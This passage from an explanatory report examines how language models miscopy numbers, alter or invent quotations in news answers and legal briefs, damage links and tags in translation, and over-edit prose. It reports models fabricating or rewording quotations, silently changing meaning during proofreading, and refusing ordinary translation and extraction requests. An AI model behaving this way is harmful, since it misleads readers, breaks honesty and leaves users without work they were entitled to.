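Errors may also depend on one another. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight tasks that included arithmetic and reversing a list. The constant-rate formula fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the text and produce a wrong token only when they cross a threshold.

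Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, reflects the amount of noise, and the other, q, reflects how many kinds of wrong answer compete with the right one. When q is 2, the probability of a perfect answer for a list of c items simplifies to

1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)).

The table compares this curve with the constant-rate formula, where r is chosen so that the two agree at 5,000 items. The values illustrate the shapes of the two curves and aren't measurements from any model.

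| Items | Constant error rate | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,500 | 78% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 21% |

If copying follows the threshold curve, a trial on short documents does little to predict errors in long ones. Raju and Netrapalli didn't test plain copying, but they did test reversing a list, which is a similar task.

### Copying long lists of numbers

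Haque and colleagues found a drop of this kind in their transcription test, where many runs were complete with 100 numbers but none were with 300. A limit on output length may have been partly responsible, because the best run contained 269 numbers when the list had 300 and only 271 when it had 500. If random slips were the only problem, the best run should have copied more numbers from the longer list.

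A rough calculation makes an output limit plausible. A typical number in the test has 28 digits and might take about 15 tokens with its variable name. At that rate, 270 numbers would take about 4,050 tokens, just under the common limit of 4,096. Haque and colleagues didn't have the output lengths, so they couldn't confirm that the models had been cut off.

An output limit would remove the end of a list and leave the beginning, so it can't explain why 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500 contained none of the expected numbers. The average proportion of numbers copied fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500. If the error rate for each number were constant, that proportion would have stayed the same.

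Individual models' results also varied widely between runs. Given 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b included at least 214 in half of its runs but none in a quarter. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, completed 94.5% of its runs with 100 numbers, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion, completed none. The scoring counted rounded numbers as missing, so some of the low scores may partly reflect reformatting.

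The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. In tests by Guo and colleagues, newer models copied random strings of up to 3,000 characters almost perfectly. That is about the length of a list of 100 of these decimals, so it is unclear how the newer models would handle 300.

### The pull towards likely text

Models can also copy meaning instead of exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies two groups of attention heads in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads carry the meaning of a whole word, which is useful for translation and finding synonyms.

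Feucht and colleagues disabled each group by replacing its output with an average value. Without the concept heads, the models got worse at translation but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, they failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. They could copy lists of English words with either group disabled, because both groups can do this. The separation was less clear in the oldest of the four models, Pythia.

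With 32 of its token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to the more usual "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama 3 did something similar with code, rewriting a four-line Python loop as a single line meant to do the same job. So these models contain a mechanism that can keep the meaning while changing the words. It may also cause the paraphrases users see from intact models, but that is conjecture.

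A language model could silently correct a misspelling in the source because the correct spelling is more common in ordinary usage. Suppose ordinary usage makes "receive" 1,000 times as likely as "recieve", while the match with the source makes "recieve" 100,000 times as likely as "receive". If the two influences multiply, "recieve" is 100 times as likely overall. A system that picks words in proportion to their probability would then correct the spelling about 1% of the time. One that always picks the most likely word would keep the misspelling, unless the match with the source were much weaker. These figures are invented, but they show how one unusual word can be far more likely to be miscopied than the average token.

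The same reasoning suggests that a model might round £19.98 to £20 or turn Jon Smyth into John Smith. None of these experiments measured how often models make such changes while copying. Haque and colleagues propose another untested explanation, that training models to be helpful and concise may encourage them to shorten long, repetitive material. An order number such as PO-4471-B8 has no more familiar version for the model to substitute, but it also has no grammar or meaning to help the model recover after a slip.

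### How tokens split numbers and codes

Changing the format of a number can change its tokens even when every digit stays the same. The digits after WEST in Harrow's account number are 1234 5698 7654 32. A tokenizer that cuts each group into threes from the left produces these pieces:

| Format | Digit tokens |
|---|---|
| With spaces | 123, 4, 569, 8, 765, 4, 32 |
| Without spaces | 123, 456, 987, 654, 32 |

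If a payment form doesn't allow spaces, the model can't copy the tokens in order. It has to write the tokens 456, 987 and 654, none of which is in the source. Removing the spaces is therefore probably riskier than copying the number as it stands, though none of these experiments tested this.

Splitting text into tokens also makes repeated characters harder to copy. Guo and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each. A string of 302 b's becomes the same 75 tokens followed by one token of two b's. To copy the longer string correctly, a model has to produce exactly 75 identical tokens and then the shorter one.

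## Quotations in summaries and news answers

A summary should mostly paraphrase its source, but anything inside quotation marks must match the source word for word. A language model generates the paraphrase and the quotations in the same way, so it can reword the quotations too.

In Harrow's notice, the warehouse manager's message is "We will recieve the goods on Friday". A summary could misreport it in several ways besides changing the spelling.

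| Change | Possible result | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | "Receiving goods Friday" | The manager writes in note form, which is mostly harmless |
| Merging | "We will receive 40 valves on Friday" | The manager confirmed the quantity, which comes from Harrow's order line |
| Change of person | "They will receive the goods on Friday" | The manager was writing about somebody else's delivery |
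| Change of tense | "We received the goods on Friday" | The goods have arrived, and Harrow has written proof |

Without quotation marks, two of these changes would be normal. Reported speech turns "we will" into "they would", and a summary may fairly state that the warehouse expects 40 valves on Friday. "We received" would still be wrong.

### The EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) measures how often AI news answers misquote people. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and some added local ones. Each broadcaster prompted the assistants to use its own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants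 from their websites lifted the blocks while collecting the answers.

Journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They compared direct quotations with the cited source and checked that the speaker was correctly identified. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The figures for quotations cover only the shared questions. Of the 2,709 answers to those questions, 1,053 contained a direct quotation.

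| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant problem | Lesser problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| All | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) |

The study's main figure for quotations is 12%, the share of answers with quotations that had significant problems with them. Including lesser problems, which also matter to readers who need verbatim quotations, brings the total to 40%. The ratings also covered quotations with the right words but the wrong speaker, so the 40% is not purely a rate of changed wording. Of all 2,709 answers, including those without quotations, just under 5% had significant problems with quotations.

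In 87 of the 128 worst answers, a faulty quotation cited the broadcaster whose journalists were rating the answer, so they could check the quotation against their own archive. In another 51 answers, the journalists couldn't decide whether the quotations were accurate. Gemini wrote 29 of those, probably because it so often omitted sources or gave unhelpful ones. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest error rate, but did worst at giving readers enough context.

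### Altered and fabricated quotations

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), defines several kinds of quotation error. A fabricated quotation is "completely invented rather than incorrectly rendered". An altered quotation only partly matches what somebody said. The toolkit has separate categories for quotations with a wrong or misleading speaker and for verbatim text that lacks quotation marks. The study's published counts don't separate these categories, so it's unclear how much of the 12% was alteration and how much was invention.

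The published examples include most of the changes in the Harrow table. Perplexity changed nearly every important word in a remark by Sharon Graham, the head of the British trade union Unite, about a strike by refuse collectors. She had put the possible loss at up to £8,000 and said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity kept the figure but made her language less plain and less angry, writing that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation".

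Gemini altered a line from a French radio programme. Radio France's transcript has "c'était pas" ("it wasn't"), but Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas" ("it isn't"), changing the tense and restoring the "ne" that French speakers often drop. It also added "non, non" at the end. The result is more grammatical than the original.

ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. According to a Radio-Canada journalist, Trudeau actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist thought ChatGPT's version probably came from those reports, which would mean it combined Trudeau's word "stupid" with the reporters' words "trade war".

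An altered quotation can also make a different claim. The European Parliament said of Türkiye that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the end of the quotation to say that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a refusal to negotiate into a judgement on Türkiye's progress. ChatGPT quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to Volodymyr Zelensky, while the cited source attributed them to his economy minister.

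Fabrication is harder to establish because it requires showing that no original exists. Gemini claimed that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, and put the description in quotation marks. The German broadcaster ZDF couldn't find the quotation in the cited source, and the EBU says only that it appears to be invented. A heavy paraphrase can look like a fabrication if nobody finds the original. The source of Graham's remark is recognisable mainly because the £8,000 and the sentence structure survived.

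### Search results and supplied documents

The assistants in the study had to find their own sources on the web, so the study doesn't measure how well they summarise a document that a user supplies. A false quotation could result from a search that found the wrong page, or from combining several pages. The Trudeau quotation may be an example. Pasting a complete article into the chat removes most of that risk, though the model can still compress or paraphrase what it quotes. The error rate for supplied documents could therefore be well below 12%, but the study gives no basis for an estimate.

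An earlier BBC study, which collected answers in December 2024, had a similar design. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses*, the BBC gave the same four assistants access to its website and asked them to use its articles where possible. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations sourced from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited.

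The two studies' figures of 13% and 12% are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of quotations and the later one is a share of answers that contain quotations. If 100 answers contain three quotations each, and 12 of the answers have one bad quotation, then 12% of the answers are faulty but only 4% of the quotations are. The later figure also excludes lesser problems, while the earlier one seems to include any altered quotation.

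The EBU compares the BBC's own answers from both rounds. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that measure combines quotations with other facts, and the EBU does not compare quotations separately. The BBC also switched from paid versions of several assistants in the first round to free versions in the second.

No repeat of the larger study seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on a July event, still relied on the October 2025 figures. The broadcasters had tested older products. ChatGPT was using GPT-4o at the time and had already moved to GPT-5 when the study came out. Newer assistants may misquote less often, but the study can't establish their current rate.

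### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a Python charting library. He had rejected code from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he hadn't written. Two days later, Ars Technica acknowledged in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated them.

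Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces a statement in which Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility. He was ill and in a hurry when he asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase in his notes. He used the notes as quotations without checking them against the blog.

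Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his website blocks AI systems from reading it, so he supposed that ChatGPT had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. Edwards, however, described ChatGPT altering text it had been given. His account deserves more weight because he knew what he had typed and Shambaugh didn't.

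Even if that account is correct, the case is weak evidence of how accurately ChatGPT copies. Edwards had asked it about a refusal and hadn't requested exact words, so a paraphrase may have been a reasonable part of its answer. It also isn't clear from his statement whether ChatGPT put the quotation marks around the paraphrase or he added them later.

The false quotations were easy to disprove because the article linked to the blog. Shambaugh recognised that the words weren't his, and readers noticed they weren't in his post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found that another quotation, about "the boundary between human intent and machine output", wasn't in the blog either. Ars Technica withdrew the article and, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, later dismissed Edwards.

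### The Mediahuis case

In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC investigated articles by Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor-in-chief. He had run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis and was now writing about journalism as a fellow there. Euronews (2026) reported that NRC had found dozens of false quotations in 15 of his 53 articles. Some weren't in the news articles or scientific studies he cited. Seven people confirmed that they had never said what he attributed to them, and Mediahuis suspended him.

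Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and then worked from the summaries. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) quotes his admission that he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" and should have presented the words as paraphrases. He added that some were his own interpretation of what people had said. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) names the tools as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook. The last is presumably NotebookLM, which is designed to answer from documents the user supplies, but it is unclear which tool produced which quotation.

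One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted wrote the CJR article, and she rejects his explanation. In a piece about a CJR issue on the future of journalism, he had attributed quotations to eight people, and according to her none of those quotations appeared in the issue. She searched for any occasion when she might have talked about "immersive knowledge", as he claimed she had, and found only a speech by somebody else. She argues that a paraphrase needs an original. Those quotations therefore look invented, even if others in his articles began as real statements that a summary had reworded.

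Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, uncovered the problem when he looked for the quotations in the CJR issue that the piece was about and couldn't find them there or anywhere else. He had become suspicious of the piece and contacted CJR. Vandermeersch could have done the same search before publishing. Edwards and Vandermeersch both say they took quotations from intermediate notes that an AI tool had helped write. Going back to the original for each quotation would have prevented the error, as would software that inserts passages directly from the source.

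### Misquoted judgments

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court documents. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. A few of the cases he cited didn't exist, and others were real but didn't contain the quoted words. The lawyer said he had written the draft himself and used ChatGPT to improve the writing. He didn't read the result before filing it, and the court fined him $10,000.

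In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, before the High Court in London in June 2025, 18 of the 45 citations in the claimant's documents were to cases that didn't exist, and many of the real cases didn't contain the quotations attributed to them. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

An invented case is easier to catch than a false quotation from a real one, because a search of a legal database won't find the case. When the case is real, its name, court and date are correct, so the opposing lawyer has to open the judgment and look for the quoted sentence.

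## Links, identifiers and markup in translation

Suppose Harrow adds this line to its notice: "Confirm order PO-4471-B8 at `portal.harrow.example/confirm`". In Spanish it should read "Confirme el pedido PO-4471-B8 en `portal.harrow.example/confirm`". The first "confirm" in the English is a request to the customer, so it has to be translated. The second has to stay as it is because it is part of a web address, and the page doesn't exist under a Spanish name.

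Translation mixes copying and rewriting more closely than other transformation tasks do, because the translator has to copy a link exactly while translating the words around it. Translating a sentence like Harrow's presumably requires both groups of attention heads that Feucht and colleagues identified, those that copy tokens and those that carry meaning, within a few words.

### A test of nine kinds of string

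Wisniewski and colleagues measured how often translation systems preserve embedded strings such as email addresses and bank account numbers. They had Gemma 2, a small Google model, write sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian, each containing one such string. After filtering, they kept 1,000 sentences per language for each of nine kinds of string, or 36,000 in all. Eight systems then translated every sentence into the other three languages.

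A program scored each translation by using a regular expression to find the string in the source, then looking for one of the same kind in the translation. The translation passed only if the two were identical. If they differed, the researchers recorded the edit distance, and if the translation contained no such string, they noted that it was missing.

| System | Strings preserved | Without emojis | General quality |
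|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 95.9% | 95.8% | 0.720 |
| Google Translate | 93.3% | 92.7% | 0.760 |
| MADLAD 7B | 85.4% | 85.9% | 0.713 |
| mBART | 81.6% | 91.6% | 0.705 |
| M2M100 | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.710 |
| NLLB | 78.4% | 87.5% | 0.714 |
| SeamlessM4T | 69.1% | 77.7% | 0.718 |
| OPUS | 45.7% | 51.4% | 0.704 |

The first two columns weight every kind of string equally. The last column comes from CometKiwi, a neural network that estimates translation quality by comparing the translation with its source. OPUS, a family of small models, lost or altered more than half of the strings, but its quality score is only 0.016 below EuroLLM's, so someone choosing a system by that score would hardly notice the problem.

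The systems preserved IP addresses, phone numbers and book numbers most often, about 91% of the time on average. Codes that mix letters and digits, like Harrow's order number, were harder for the best systems, and no system preserved more than 89% of them.

The scoring would miss some damage to a link like the one in Harrow's original notice, because the published search pattern for web addresses includes neither `&` nor `%`. Even if the link began with `https://`, the program would compare it only up to the first `&`, so a translation that damaged the `sig` code at the end would pass.

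### Why strings changed or disappeared

Five systems lost nearly all emojis, keeping between 0.02% and 5.3% of them. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers without byte-level support. Byte-level support lets a tokenizer represent any unfamiliar character by its bytes. Without it, the tokenizer typically substitutes a general "unknown" token, so the model cannot recover which emoji the source contained.

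Other strings contained words that a system could translate. Google Translate made these changes, which the researchers verified in January 2025:

| Source | Translation |
|---|---|
| `www.irgendwohin.com` | `www.somewhere.com` |
| `liebevollchenpinguin@aya.at` | `lovingchenpinguin@aya.at` |
| `@klimatyzacja` | `@airconditioning` |
| `tenotypic123CBSprk` | `tenotypisch123CBSprk` |

The new addresses look as valid as the old ones and could belong to somebody else. Google Translate also dropped a phone number from a German sentence about old rats playing cards. Many of Gemma's sentences are this odd, so numbers may survive more often in ordinary business letters, where their purpose is obvious.

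How a system splits strings into tokens may matter too. EuroLLM split one sample number into 30 tokens, mostly single digits, while OPUS split it into 12, mostly pairs of digits. Across seven systems, those that split strings more finely tended to preserve more of them, but with so few systems this could easily be chance. String length had a clearer effect within some systems. For OPUS, the correlation between an email address's token count and the likelihood of an error was 0.82. Longer surrounding sentences didn't make copying more accurate overall, and some systems, including OPUS, did worse on them.

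Adding a sentence that told EuroLLM 9B to leave such elements unchanged helped a little, raising its average from 94.8% to 95.9% and removing about a fifth of the errors.

### Results from later models

The systems that Wisniewski and colleagues ran themselves had at most nine billion parameters, and the team tested none of the large general models that many people now use for translation. Later work partly addresses this gap.

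*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions given to human translators for four collections of social media posts. All four sets of instructions called for copying links, user names and emojis, but they differed on hashtags. Two called for copying them, one for translating them, and one for translating only those that formed part of a sentence.

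The models didn't always follow even the rules that the human translators agreed on. One collection of French tweets had 88 user names per 100 lines. Given a plain request to translate, Gemma 2 kept 11, Llama 3.1 kept 27, and Tower, a model trained for translation, kept 88. Many tweets opened with a list of people being addressed, which the general models left out. NLLB produced 91, so it must have invented or repeated some. The count covered only whether user names were present, so even Tower's 88 may include altered ones.

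With explicit rules, Gemma 2 kept more user names, and its translation scores on those tweets rose by up to nine points out of 100. But it still changed `#WorldCup` to `#Weltmeisterschaft` despite an instruction to copy hashtags. Llama 3.1 refused up to 8% of requests in some collections, often because of offensive language, and when it refused, every string in the post was lost.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian language-technology lab AI4Bharat, used a newer and larger model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, to translate English documents into 12 Indian languages. The team told the model to leave code, formulas, links and file paths intact. For some versions, they also told it to use native numerals in ordinary prose, such as १४ for 14 in Hindi, but keep the usual digits inside links and code. Preserving numerals was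 one of two recurring problems that the team singled out for analysis. The same model graded the translations, and documents that scored at least 75 out of 100 stayed in the collection, so one wrong digit in a link may not have excluded a document.

Hashmat and colleagues avoided a similar conflict by writing separate prompts for their Urdu translations. The prompt for software tasks requires code, links, numbers and units to remain byte-identical. The prompt for general text doesn't list numbers among the things to leave unchanged.

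Units need protection because a translation can keep a number but change its unit. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish version of a law question about a 200-acre plot. The translation first gives the area as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much land. A program that searched only for "200" would miss this error.

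TranslateGemma, Google's dedicated translation model, accepts no instructions beyond the translation request, according to *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026).

### How localisation software handles markup

Companies that translate websites and manuals have long kept most of the markup away from the translator. Suppose Harrow's website contains this line:

`<p>Return valves with a <b>red</b> label using <a href="https://portal.harrow.example/returns?id=7Q2">this form</a>.</p>`

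A typical localisation program processes it in four steps:

1. It separates the text from the rest of the file. The rest, including the web address, stays behind as a skeleton.
2. It writes the text to an exchange file, often in XLIFF (XML Localization Interchange File Format), which pairs each source segment with its translation. Numbered codes represent the tags inside the sentence: `Return valves with a <g id="1">red</g> label using <g id="2">this form</g>.`
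3. A person or a model translates the segment: `Devuelva las válvulas con etiqueta <g id="1">roja</g> mediante <g id="2">este formulario</g>.`
4. The program merges the translation into the skeleton and restores the original tags.

If the program replaces a link's web address with a placeholder before translation, the translator never receives the address, so a translation error can't alter it. An error can still alter a web address written out in the visible text unless the program replaces that too. The codes that mark bold and linked text must still surround the right words after translation, even when the word order changes. For example, "red" comes before "label" in English but after it in Spanish.

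One solution, called detag-and-project, removes the codes before translation. A second program then matches words in the original to words in the translation, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meanings. It pairs "red" with "roja" and puts the bold tags around "roja". The alternative is to give the model the tagged text and have it place the codes itself. Some newer translation models support this, including the two described in the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025).

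Word alignment has trouble when no single phrase in the translation matches the original. *Just Use XML* (Thennal D K, Biemann and Hatzel, 2026) gives the example of a tagged pronoun that a natural Japanese translation omits, leaving no word to tag. A model given the tagged text can keep the pronoun, though the result may be less idiomatic.

Thennal D K and colleagues wanted to transfer labels in training data, which poses the same problem as transferring bold text. They fine-tuned NLLB on about 150,000 examples of tagged software documentation and tested it on translation from English into 11 languages. They scored the tagged phrases with F1, which combines the share of expected phrases that a system got right with the share of the phrases it tagged that were right.

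| Method | Tagged phrases (F1) | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLLB with word alignment | 50.6 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B with tagged text | 78.1 | 69.6 |
| Further-trained NLLB with tagged text | 79.2 | 82.4 |

COMET is related to CometKiwi but also uses a human translation for comparison. The further-trained model placed far more tags correctly than word alignment did, without lowering translation quality. But the test was lenient, counting a tagged phrase as correct if it was at least 50% similar to the expected one. In a separate test, the further-trained model kept 92.5% of tags in the simplest arrangement and 69.3% in the most complex.

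### Tags in Czech public information

In *CzechDocs*, Jon and Bojar (2026) compared the two methods on web pages and got a different result. They collected 77 documents, mostly information for foreigners in the Czech Republic, in 316 language versions. About 90% of the segments contain at least one tag. The comparison used 19 of the documents and two small models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B.

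Their measure was BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference. It calculates the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If those shares are p₁ to p₄,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP is a penalty for short translations. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. Jon and Bojar calculated BLEU once with the tags included and once without them.

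| Method | gpt-4.1-nano, with tags | gpt-4.1-nano, plain text | Aya, with tags | Aya, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags in input or output | 0.9 | 55.7 | 0.8 | 51.8 |
| Tagged input, ordinary request | 25.4 | 54.6 | 75.7 | 52.4 |
| Tagged input, request to keep tags | 87.8 | 55.4 | 83.6 | 51.4 |
| The same, with the rest of the document as context | 79.5 | 54.6 | not reported | not reported |
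| Detag-and-project | 89.0 | 50.4 | 89.6 | 49.5 |

Asking gpt-4.1-nano for the tags raised its score including tags from 25.4 to 87.8, with almost no change in the plain text. Supplying the rest of the document as context then lowered that score to 79.5.

Projection gave both models their highest scores with tags, but gpt-4.1-nano's plain-text score oddly fell from 55.7 to 50.4, even though the model received the same plain text and the same request in both cases. The program presumably introduced the errors when it put the tags back, though Jon and Bojar don't explain the drop. Each method did much better than the other on some documents, so a company would do well to try both on its own files.

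### What BLEU can't detect

The 0.9 in the first row of the table is the score of a usable translation that lacks only the tags. Segments in the full collection average 4.5 words and 2.1 tags, and a tag such as `<g id="1">` can count as eight separate units. The reference with tags could therefore be about five times as long as the plain translation. This difference in length alone would multiply the score by e^(1 − 5), or about 0.02.

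The same arithmetic helps explain why the scores with tags reach the high eighties while those for plain text stay near 55. Tags usually have one right form, but a sentence has many good translations. A translation can therefore score high with tags even if many of its words are wrong.

BLEU is also a poor test of exactness. Suppose a 20-word translation matches the reference except for one word in the middle. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, which gives a score of about 86. The score is the same whether the differing word is a harmless synonym or a wrong number of days in a contract. In a 2,000-word document, the same error gives a score of 99.9.

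BLEU can also give a translation system credit for text it merely copied. Test sentences often contain many names, and *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) raises the concern that a system could earn points by copying only the names.

### Training models to keep the structure

*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure called XML-Match. A document passes only if its tags form exactly the same tree as those in the reference, so one missing bold tag makes it fail. The reference trees for the paper's software manuals had about 27 nodes on average.

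They first trained Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, on translated documents. Such training teaches a model to predict each next token, and one missing closing tag barely affects the average. They therefore added a second stage that rewards the structure of the finished document. The reward, TreeSim, applies the idea of edit distance to the tree:

TreeSim = 1 − d / n,

where d is the number of nodes that have to be inserted, deleted or renamed to match the reference, and n is the size of the larger tree. An output that loses one of 27 nodes scores 1 − 1/27, or 0.96. One that software can't read as XML at all scores −0.1.

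The model translates each document eight times, and the training program compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation lets even a small fault have a large effect. If seven translations are perfect and the eighth lacks tags, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether one tag is missing or ten.

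The table shows the share of 190 test documents that passed XML-Match.

| Direction | Prompting | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 76.8% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Chinese to English | 82.1% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| English to Japanese | 67.4% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Japanese to English | 80.0% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

The second stage added 3.7 percentage points on average, and BLEU for the text without tags hardly changed. One in eight documents still had the wrong structure. TreeSim also does not score the words between the tags, so a translation with perfect tags and a wrong account number would receive the full reward.

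When Song and colleagues rewarded only valid XML, without comparing it to the reference, both the structure and the translation got worse. Checking validity alone can miss lost tags, because a document can lose half its tags and still be valid XML.

They also tried a method closer to ordinary localisation, in which a program extracts the text, a model translates it sentence by sentence, and the program reassembles the document. This method guarantees the overall structure but not the position of tags inside sentences, and it scored lower on XML-Match when translating from English to Japanese. Supplying the whole document as context for each sentence also made translation 5.7 times slower.

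### Selective translation of training data

Developers also translate examples used to train language models, many of which contain code and links. If a translation system changes a variable name in one place but not another, the model trains on a program that doesn't run. Paul and colleagues tested whether their rules for leaving such material unchanged produced better Hindi training data. They compared translations by Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the rules, with those by Google's commercial translation service, which was not.

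Another language model graded both sets for fluency, accuracy, natural phrasing, terminology and format. The filter kept only examples with full marks in all five, removing about half of Llama's translations and slightly more of Google's. Llama's advantage in the grading was clearest for coding, tool use and instruction-following.

Paul and colleagues then trained a small Hindi model on each set. With 20,000 to 100,000 filtered examples, the model did better on all four Hindi tests when trained on Llama's translations. With 60,000 examples, for instance, it solved 42.2% of school mathematics problems, compared with 38.4% when trained on Google's translations. With all 200,000 unfiltered examples, the model trained on Google's translations did better on three of the four tests. Paul and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that Llama's translations were consistently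 better.

Nobody counted how many links or lines of code survived in the tests. The grading model also rated Llama's translations as more fluent, which could account for some of the gains.

The rules may also protect too much. One requires the model to keep the content of tables, lists and bullet points as it is. A model that followed this literally would leave a bulleted list of delivery instructions in English in a document meant for Hindi readers, and the list would pass an exact-match check.

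## Unrequested changes when a model rewrites a document

A model asked to proofread a document may over-edit, meaning it changes content the user didn't ask it to change. In Harrow's notice, it might correct a comma, as asked, but also change "shall replace" to "will gladly replace".

Three studies from 2026 measured over-editing in ordinary prose. None counted changes to quotations or contract clauses separately, but the kinds of over-editing they found can also affect quoted text.

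### Corrections that change the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of revision: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion.

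A student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, which was already fine. It reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which the new reason contradicts. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition.

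When asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjective use by 40% to 87% and cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%. When the students revised their own essays, their use of any one word class typically changed by less than 5%.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the essays' meaning by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. These distances can't show which claims changed, so the reversed argument is only an example of what can happen, not evidence of how often it does.

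The comments in the grammar test covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model may have changed the content to act on them. But the comments can't fully explain the changes, because the models shifted the emotional language more when they received no comments.

A request for grammar corrections therefore does little to protect a quotation. Changes to pronouns are especially risky because pronouns often show who is doing what. If "We will recieve the goods on Friday" became "Goods will arrive on Friday", the sentence would be correct and idiomatic, but the manager would no longer be promising to receive anything. In a contract clause, an error like the student's reversed comparison could swap the parties or drop an exception.

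### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

A user who dislikes such changes can ask the model to preserve the author's voice. van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested this on 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, producing 2,700 rewrites. They were asked once to improve the story while preserving its meaning, once to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and once simply to rewrite it.

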